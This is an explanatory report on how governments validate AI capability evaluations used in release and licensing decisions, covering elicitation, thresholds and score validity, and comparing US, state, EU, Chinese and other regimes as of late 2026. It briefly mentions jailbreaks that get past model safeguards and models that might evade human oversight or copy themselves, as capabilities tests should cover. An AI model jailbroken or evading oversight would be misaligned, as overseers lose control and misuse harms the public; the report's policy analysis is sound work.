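# How regulators validate AI capability evaluations used in model licensing

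## What it means to decide an AI model's release on test results

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and governments have begun to act on the results. A release decision, whoever makes it, is a decision to allow, delay, restrict or withdraw access to a model. For most software, the developer decides alone. The decision is harder for the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, because a product sold for writing code can also help someone break into a hospital's network, and nobody can tell from a model's design whether it has such abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that models pick them up in training, often without their developers intending it, so someone has to test for them. Officials then receive mostly a set of scores, and must judge whether those scores are strong enough evidence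 for a decision that may cost a company a great deal of money or expose the public to a new kind of attack.

### The terms, with one example

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues, most of whom worked at AI developers, distinguished it from an alignment evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do. A model may be able to attack a network but never do so unprompted. That is little reassurance against misuse, because a user can tell the model to attack.

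Finding software flaws is the first item on their list of dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the source code of fifty programs, each with one known security flaw, and the model finds thirty of the flaws. Suppose also that a company policy or an agency's rule requires special treatment for any model that finds half or more. Half is then the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the treatment changes. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's best performance, through better instructions, extra tools, further training or more attempts. It matters because a model can score low either because it is weak or because the evaluator made too little effort, and the score alone doesn't show which.

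A safeguard test assumes the model has the ability and checks whether its protections stop people from using it, including through jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Capability tests and safeguard tests can rank the safety of two models in opposite orders. One model might find thirty flaws for an evaluator with full access but refuse nearly every stranger who asks for the same help. A second model that finds only three flaws and refuses nobody might still be safer than the first.

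Verification and validation are different tasks. Verifying the fifty-program test means checking that this version of the model ran with the reported tools on the reported programs, that the thirty flaws were real, and that the model met whatever requirement the developer says it met. Validating the test means showing that the count measures what the decision depends on, accurately enough for that decision, which measurement specialists discuss as construct validity. An inspector with the logs could verify the test in an afternoon without learning whether success on fifty short programs predicts success on the software that runs a bank.

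### From the test to the decision

Deciding a model's release on test results takes seven steps: choosing the harm to test for, choosing a task to represent it, running the model, scoring its performance, comparing the score with a threshold, judging the safeguards, and making the decision. Each step can go wrong differently, and later steps seldom correct earlier errors.

"Cyberattack" is too vague a harm to test. Finding software flaws helps both attackers who exploit them and engineers who fix them, so the evaluator has to specify who would do what to whom. Evaluators may be tempted to pick the harm that is easiest to test, or the one in the news. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to the ability to build other AI systems, and expected the riskiest cases to combine several of them. Testing each capability separately could produce nine reassuring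 results and still miss such a combination.

The task also differs from a real attack. Fifty short programs with one flaw each stand in for millions of lines of code with an unknown number of flaws, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The test may therefore understate or overstate the danger. If the fifty flaws are old and public, they may have been in the model's training data, and the score then reflects memory as much as skill.

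*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts, several of which concern how the model is run: the exact version, the instructions, the tools it can use, and the inference budget, meaning how much computing or how many queries the evaluator allows. A developer that tests one version and releases another has not evaluated the model it releases. The inference budget can also change the result. If a weaker model has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of finding that flaw at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Allowing ten attempts per program instead of one therefore moves the model from far below the 50% threshold to far above it. The true gain is smaller because real attempts are not independent, since a model is likely to miss the same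 hard flaws repeatedly. Somebody must also pick the right answer out of the ten. An agency that sees only the percentage cannot tell how many attempts the model was allowed.

The evaluator must then decide how to score the model. Carro and colleagues warned against confusing the criterion, the quality the evaluator cares about, with the metric, the formula used to measure it. In the example, the criterion is skill at finding flaws and the metric is the share of known flaws the model points to. A model that flagged every line of every program would score 100%, so the evaluator also has to count false alarms. The evaluator must also decide whether naming the right file is enough or whether the model must explain what is wrong.

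Thirty out of fifty is 60%, which is over the threshold. But fifty programs is a small sample. Even if they are a random draw from the software that matters, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to about 73%, so the model may be under the threshold. A baseline also helps, because the model's result matters much less if free scanning tools already find twenty-eight of the fifty than if they find two. Somebody chose the threshold of one half rather than deriving it from the data.

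A model that exceeds the threshold may still be fit for release. Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment, and then require very strong controls and very strong assurance about its behaviour. The decision then depends on the safeguards, and the evidence about them is hard to interpret. One successful jailbreak proves that a gap exists, but a month without one may mean either that the protection is strong or that the testers lacked skill or time. There is also no obvious pass mark, because a single leak matters little for some harms and enormously for others.

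After testing, a developer can refuse to release the model, change the release plan, or widen access gradually as evidence comes in. Developers may decide too quickly, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested that standards or regulation might set a minimum period for testing before release. The decision can also become outdated as users find new uses for the model and developers update it, so a decision that was sound in June may no longer be sound in September.

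### Licence, condition or request

Governments can use the same test results under very different legal arrangements. A statutory licensing law forbids release without permission, names the agency that grants it and usually sets out the grounds for the decision and how to appeal. An export licence is formally narrower. It permits a company to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. Export control laws were not written to decide whether a product is safe for the public at home. But when a company serves a model over the internet to customers everywhere, a sudden demand for an export licence can work like an order to withdraw it. Export controls were the legal tool used in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5.

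Conditional approval describes the terms of a permission rather than its legal source. An agency might let a developer release the flaw-finding model only to vetted security firms, or to everyone if the developer monitors use and reports jailbreaks. In a voluntary review, the developer gives the agency early access to test the model and give its opinion, but can still legally release it whatever the agency concludes. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on its face sets up a voluntary review.

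De facto licensing means that release depends in practice on government consent although no law creates a licence. Whether it exists depends on what happens to a developer who says no, not on the wording of an order. The American order contains a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Yet Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) said the order appeared intended to promote much the same result as a mandatory regime through voluntary participation. By late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still considered it an open question whether the scheme was truly voluntary. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto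 AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) used the term in its headline and noted that the government had not published the framework or said which models it covers. A company refused a statutory licence can usually read the criteria and contest the refusal, but without a law there may be no criteria and no formal refusal.

### Five functions and who holds them

"The regulator evaluates the model" covers five separate jobs: setting the standard (choosing the harms, the tests and the threshold), running the test, checking it, deciding from the results whether the model can be released, and hearing any appeal.

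The developer, an independent evaluator (a body outside both the developer and the government) or a public agency could run the tests, set the threshold and judge the result, with appeals usually going to the courts. Shevlane and colleagues thought that nothing could replace the developer's own tests, because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders get through an ordinary connection. That is a good reason for the developer to run tests, but not for it to also set the threshold and judge the result, since it earns money only if the model ships. They proposed adding outside researchers and external auditors, and allowed that in a mature system an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. If an agency writes the test, runs it and decides on the result, nobody outside the agency checks the work. An independent evaluator who checks a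 test is limited by the developer's records and the access it allows.

Separating checking from deciding also has drawbacks. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, the legal scholar Jasanoff (1993) described how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up a board of three scientists to hear scientific witnesses on the sweetener aspartame, rather like a court. The board wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved it for certain tabletop uses without waiting for them. Although the two roles were clearly separated, Jasanoff doubted that the separation had much improved the agency's assessment.

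### Where science stops and policy starts

Disputes over a test often become disputes over who decided what it should measure. Jasanoff's account of regulatory science, research done to support official decisions, partly explains why. Mark Rushefsky used the term in 1986 (Nerlich, 2014), and Jasanoff later contrasted it with ordinary research science. University researchers look for original results, publish them, answer to their peers, and can always wait for more data. Regulatory science goes on mainly in government and industry, under statutory deadlines and political pressure, and many of its studies stay unpublished. Legislators, courts and the press hold it to account, and its studies must follow approved protocols and satisfy legal tests of sufficiency. Jasanoff cautioned that both are ideal types, but a pre-release test of an AI model closely fits the regulatory one. Her standard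 for such work, restated in *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015), is knowledge that passes scientific tests of acceptability and supports a reasoned decision, without leaving people exposed to harm while waiting for a certainty nobody can reach. The standard is still hard to apply, because holding back a harmless model and approving a dangerous one are both errors, and no experiment can determine how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other.

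In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) defined boundary-work as scientists' attribution of selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary against what they call non-science. They do it to expand their authority into others' territory, shut out rivals or protect their autonomy. One of his cases is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials wanted to restrict scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from technology when it argued against controls, but stressed how much technology owed to basic research when it argued for support. A threshold for AI models invites similar arguments, since a developer who dislikes it can call it political while officials can call it a technical finding. According to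 Mondaq, the American order has officials set the threshold through a "classified benchmarking process", a technical name for a procedure that includes a choice about tolerable risk. Gieryn's analysis does not establish who is right in such a dispute. Phrenology was wrong, even though the Edinburgh anatomists who expelled it from science had careers to protect.

Jasanoff argued from the history of the American ozone standard that scientists' role should stay institutionally separate, but that regulators should give up the idea that the questions themselves divide neatly into science and policy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first treated questions such as the meaning of "adverse health effect" as policy and kept them from its scientific advisers. It faced a lawsuit and sharp criticism. In the next review it let the advisers discuss these questions and won their support. The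 case is only suggestive because, as Jasanoff acknowledged, the agency had also improved its risk assessment in the meantime.

Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepted that blurring the line between science and politics can produce better policy, but worried that it could end in science that mimics politics or politics that mimics science. He proposed boundary organisations as a way to stabilise the line. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, gave three criteria for such a body: it makes room for things both sides can use for their own ends, such as a shared model or a patent; it involves people from both sides, along with professional mediators; and it stands between science and politics, with a distinct line of accountability to each. Their example closest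 to AI testing is the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry founded after years of distrust over each other's research on exhaust fumes. Each side paid about $3 million a year. An independent board governed the institute, one committee chose and oversaw the studies, and another reviewed them and published its critique alongside the results. The workshop looked for plausible cases and did not test whether such bodies work better than others. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found the institute's research to be of high quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness, a fault that would matter more for a body with thirty days to examine a model.

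## Who tests, who checks and who decides under current laws and orders

A legal text is good evidence of who is responsible for setting a test, running it, checking it or acting on the result, but not of how well they do it. Some of the powers below are too new to have a track record. Most of the texts require somebody to test the model, but few officials have clear authority to stop its release because of the results.

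### The American order and its unpublished framework

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts three departments in charge of early testing. They are the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department is only consulted, through its standards institute, NIST, although NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

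The Federal Register text assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. It is not quite clear which determination this means. The preceding sentence concerns the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director only sets the threshold. But a later paragraph lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the designation, without saying which official answers. A developer whose model scores close to the threshold would want to know whether the NSA or a committee decides.

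Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period therefore ends at a limited early release, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public launch. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so officials have some influence over who gets a model first, although the order gives them no power to refuse its release.

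Section 3 sets no pass mark for release. A model above the threshold gets a designation, but the order does not list anything its developer must then prove. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service warned of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

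The clause disclaiming licensing limits only what "this section" authorises, which is narrower than press summaries suggest. Section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. An agency with a separate power over exports could therefore use that power against a model that had just been through the voluntary review, without contradicting the order. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order. Section 3 provides no internal appeal either.

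The framework that the departments wrote under the order might fill many of these gaps, but the public cannot read it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The White House also withheld the framework itself, which was not classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from left and right that wanted the framework published, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

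A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy has produced little. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the evaluation framework "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

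There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model on the answers. That argument is weaker for the threshold and weaker still for the procedure, because knowing who runs the tests, or how a developer can object to a result, would not help anyone cheat. According to Conner, it is also unknown whether the framework prohibits sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which depends on developers for access to their models.

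### Export controls

The executive order does not change the export power that officials used in the Fable 5 dispute. That power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's regulations let it impose a licence requirement on one company by notice, without first writing a general rule. In the Congressional Research Service's view, the order treats advanced models much like the lasers and avionics that governments control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on dual-use exports.

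The comparison works best for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a company can send abroad as a file. It works less well for a model run on American servers, because a user in another country receives only the model's answers. Whether a licence requirement should cover that kind of service is a legal question that cannot be settled by a capability evaluation.

The 2018 export control statute bases decisions on national security and foreign policy, and sets no standard for how good a test must be. It also exempts Commerce's decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still apply for a licence or bring a constitutional claim, but it would struggle to get a judge to examine whether the evaluation behind the decision was sound.

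### The companies' own commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The term "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who told agencies the same day to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI, therefore became CAISSI.

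Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the arrangement's four layers, none of which involves a public body. A company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

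The auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, which is verification, not validation. The accord also gives auditors no standard to apply. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* noted that the accord doesn't specify what auditors must test or who they will be, carries no penalties, and names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counted some of this as a strength, because companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke a public promise. But a vague promise would be hard to enforce, since it would be difficult to show that a company had broken a commitment to "robust" controls. The institute itself criticized the Joint Commitment for leaving unclear when the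 government may intervene in the market and with what tools.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to their first deadlines. They will form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA (2026) reported. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will check the company against. This could be useful if auditors help write the standards, but they would then partly be checking their own work.

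### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves testing to the developer and relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a framework for its frontier models, including how it uses national and international standards. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the state can hold it to what it wrote. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires official approval before release.

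Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the American laws and bills as of October and found that Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers but names no authority to decide who qualifies. The audits are also annual rather than tied to model releases, so a company could launch a model in February and replace it in September before any auditor had looked at it.

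California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The state judges whether the evaluator is competent and independent, but it does not write the test. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

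SB 813 expressly does not require an audit to develop or deploy a model in California. Any force it has will come through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive, so a developer might pay for one to have evidence to show a jury if it is sued. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

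Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in May 2026 under which the state sets risk standards and up to five approved IVOs can assess AI systems against them. Companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The scheme covers systems, meaning products built on models, so the IVOs would not necessarily examine a frontier model before its launch.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on who evaluates frontier models, and the proposals differ most over who could block a model. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months, Kalkar and colleagues reported. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license IVOs,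 protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and overridden some state laws. Immunity makes it easier to recruit evaluators but removes one reason for them to be careful.

By early December the bills had moved towards direct government power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to a licence because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18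 months.

Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking a model much harder. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The bill differs from the MONITOR Act mainly in what happens when the evidence is weak. An ambiguous result can keep a harmless model off the market if release requires approval, but it lets a dangerous model through if the government must first establish an imminent catastrophe. Ambiguous results will be common because scores depend so much on elicitation, so the choice between these rules may matter more in practice than the choice of evaluator.

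### The European Union

The EU has the most developed binding rules. Under the AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Test results can also count towards the classification, but a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can come under the stricter rules before anyone has tested it. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

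The developer runs the test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) supplies much of the detail. Under the Code, developers are also expected to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to others already shown to be safe and for developers that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the EU's rules do not, in practice, require a third party. The Code binds only the companies that signed it. They can use it to help demonstrate compliance, but the law presumes compliance only for those that follow a harmonised European standard, and no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models.

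The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that the American order does not give the NSA. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so these powers do not amount to licensing. The Commission acts after launch, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

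The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce them, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset on 30 July, three days before that date. They also recorded only the powers each body has on paper, not whether it has the staff or budget to use them. Their study is therefore good evidence that the AI Office has the legal power to act on an evaluation, but it doesn't indicate whether the office will do so.

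### China

China comes closer to licensing services offered to the public. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

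The assessment has a numerical pass mark, which most Western rules lack. The 2024 version of the guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee told providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. A provider could do the assessment itself or hire someone else.

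These figures mostly measure what a model is willing to write, including content that the state considers politically harmful. They are easy to verify, but a model that refused the questions in the bank could pass even if it were excellent at finding software flaws. The Chinese assessment is therefore closer to a safeguard test than to a capability evaluation, and its precision doesn't make it a better measure of the dangers that worry the NSA.

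### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models that companies build elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, which they call "AI middle powers", including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They went through laws, guidance, strategies and bills provision by provision, and found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some are counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

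Only six of the 136 were in binding law. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The researchers generally made one record per section of a document, so a long guidance note can count for more than a short statute. The counts of 90 and 30 also don't measure how many actual tests involved an outsider.

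Provisions that call for safety testing are the most common type, but most of them specify no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, appear in only two documents, the EU's Code and an account by Britain's AISI of its methods. Test results may also never reach an authority. In the related area of risk assessment, Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the findings with a named authority.

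Several governments have built testing bodies without giving them power over developers. AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the capabilities and safeguards of only those frontier models that companies choose to submit. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. The strongest outside checking often comes from an older regulator. Dubai's financial centre, for example, certifies AI systems through its data protection commissioner, who already had the power to accredit certification bodies.

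However, a rule's legal status doesn't always show how much it constrains companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies and others who receive ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". If so, Japan's voluntary rules may constrain companies more than a neglected statute would elsewhere, which a count of binding provisions would not show. The study also left out defence and national security instruments, partly because governments often keep them unpublished. It would therefore have excluded any classified testing scheme like the American one, and other governments may have more such schemes than the figures suggest.

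### The regimes side by side

The table shows the formal position in early December 2026. "Release" means the public launch of a model. If a developer may legally launch without consent, the table treats the developer as the one who decides.

| Regime | Sets the test | Runs it | Checks it | Decides on release | What must be proved | What the public sees | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
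| US: Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA; NSA director determines the threshold | Federal agencies, with the developer's consent | No outside body named | Developer | Nothing for release; cyber capability for designation | The order, but not the framework, benchmarks or threshold | None under the order |
| US: export controls | No test required | No one specified | No one specified | Commerce Department, where a licence is required | That the export fits national security and foreign policy | Often little about individual cases | Limited; ordinary judicial review excluded |
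| US: Joint Commitment | Each company | Each company | Internal team, then an auditor the company chooses | Developer | That controls work as intended | No required audit report | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | State, through enforcement | Developer | That the developer meets its disclosure and reporting duties | Safety frameworks | Courts, if the state seeks penalties |
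| California SB 813 | IVO proposes methods; state sets criteria for IVOs | IVO, if a company hires one | State oversees the IVO | Developer | Nothing for release | State criteria for IVOs | Audit is relevant but not conclusive in lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, subject to audit | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Developer | That it meets the audited duties on catastrophic risk | Depends on the law's disclosure rules | Courts, if the state seeks penalties |
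| US: MONITOR Act (bill) | New regulator in Commerce | Evaluations under the regulator | Not settled | Government | Enough to obtain approval | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU: AI Act and Code | Developer, within the Act and Code | Developer; AI Office can run its own | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; AI Office | Developer; Commission can later restrict or withdraw | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | Limited; fuller reports go to the AI Office | EU courts |
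| China: 2023 Measures | State bodies | Provider or a contractor | Cyberspace authorities | Authorities, in practice, through filing | Acceptable answers and refusals | Lists of filed services | General administrative law |
| UK: AISI | AISI | AISI, with the developer's consent | No outside body named | Developer | Nothing for release | Findings AISI chooses to publish | None needed, as AISI cannot block a release |

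## When a test score is sound enough to decide on

Few of these laws and orders set a standard for test quality. Psychologists have worked on such standards since the 1950s, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly. They treat a score as valid for a particular use, not in general. A test made of fifty programs with known flaws might be good enough to help a bank choose a model for checking its own code, but not to decide whether to allow that model's public release. Validating a test means justifying the reasoning from its score to the decision, and one faulty step can make that reasoning unsound.

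### The steps between a score and a decision

Suppose a model solves 34 of the 50 tasks and an official wants to restrict its release. For the score to support that decision, solving the tasks must reflect skill at finding flaws rather than, say, recall of published ones (construct validity). A second run or a second grader must give about the same result (reliability). The 50 programs must resemble the software that attackers would target (coverage), and the model must perform roughly as well for an attacker as it did for the evaluator (transfer).

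*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar argument about software that judges people. In its example, a model accurately predicts how long staff stay in a job, and managers reject applicants with low forecasts because they read them as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions, so the forecast doesn't measure diligence, and nobody has shown that rejecting low scorers improves hiring. The forecast's accuracy is not evidence for the managers' interpretation or their decision. Applying this to model releases is an analogy, since an AI model has no dignity or career to protect. But an official who concludes that a model is dangerous because it solved 34 tasks, and then that it should be restricted, also needs separate evidence for each conclusion.

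Public benchmarks barely cover some of the dangers that worry governments. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of capabilities drawn from the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably they perform. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. Private tests may fill some of these gaps.

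The choice of tasks can also change a result when the models stay the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for these horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the change to new tasks that probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

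Reliability is easier to check, but evaluators often don't report it. Raw agreement between graders can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. He chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share may be lower in the whole field. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 on one such statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for scores used to decide whether a model can be deployed, and 0.67 for exploratory work.

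Caban makes the more ambitious claim that errors multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 80% when software simulates the users and 75% at grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. He calls this a heuristic rather than a theorem. It is a useful warning against checking only one stage, but nobody has a good way to measure "70% of the valid signal", and errors can also cancel out, as when a harsh grader offsets easy tasks. Caban could not quantify the grading stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

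The evidence mostly suggests that test scores overstate how well models do real work. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark (METR, *Notes*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice.

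That may be true of office work, but it isn't reassuring about cyberattacks. A maintainer can reject working code because it is badly written, but an attacker only needs it to work. Attackers can also ignore failed attempts and try again. The best evidence on whether test results carry over to real-world use would come from watching people attempt the harmful task with and without the model, which uplift trials try to approximate.

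### How a score can mislead

Leaked test questions push scores up. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, have public solutions, which may have been in a model's training data. One remedy is to keep the questions from developers, as NIST does in a testing programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

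*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models leaks together with saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to separate the best models. It defines a question's power to discriminate between models as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and φ is a function that peaks when θ equals c. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the question leaks into training data or developers tune their models to it. As models improve, only the hardest unleaked questions remain useful. Esposito and Zhang also assume that these questions become steeply more expensive to write, because few experts can write them, and that private test-makers spend too little because most of the benefit goes to others.

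These results follow from functions that Esposito and Zhang chose, so they explain why a test might wear out but not how fast. Their model also concerns ranking the best systems, whereas an agency with a fixed threshold needs questions near that threshold, even if the leading models passed it long ago. An old test could be useless for comparing the leaders and still good enough to show that a smaller model has crossed the threshold. Esposito and Zhang's main policy proposal is to protect the questions while publishing the procedures, but the White House has withheld both.

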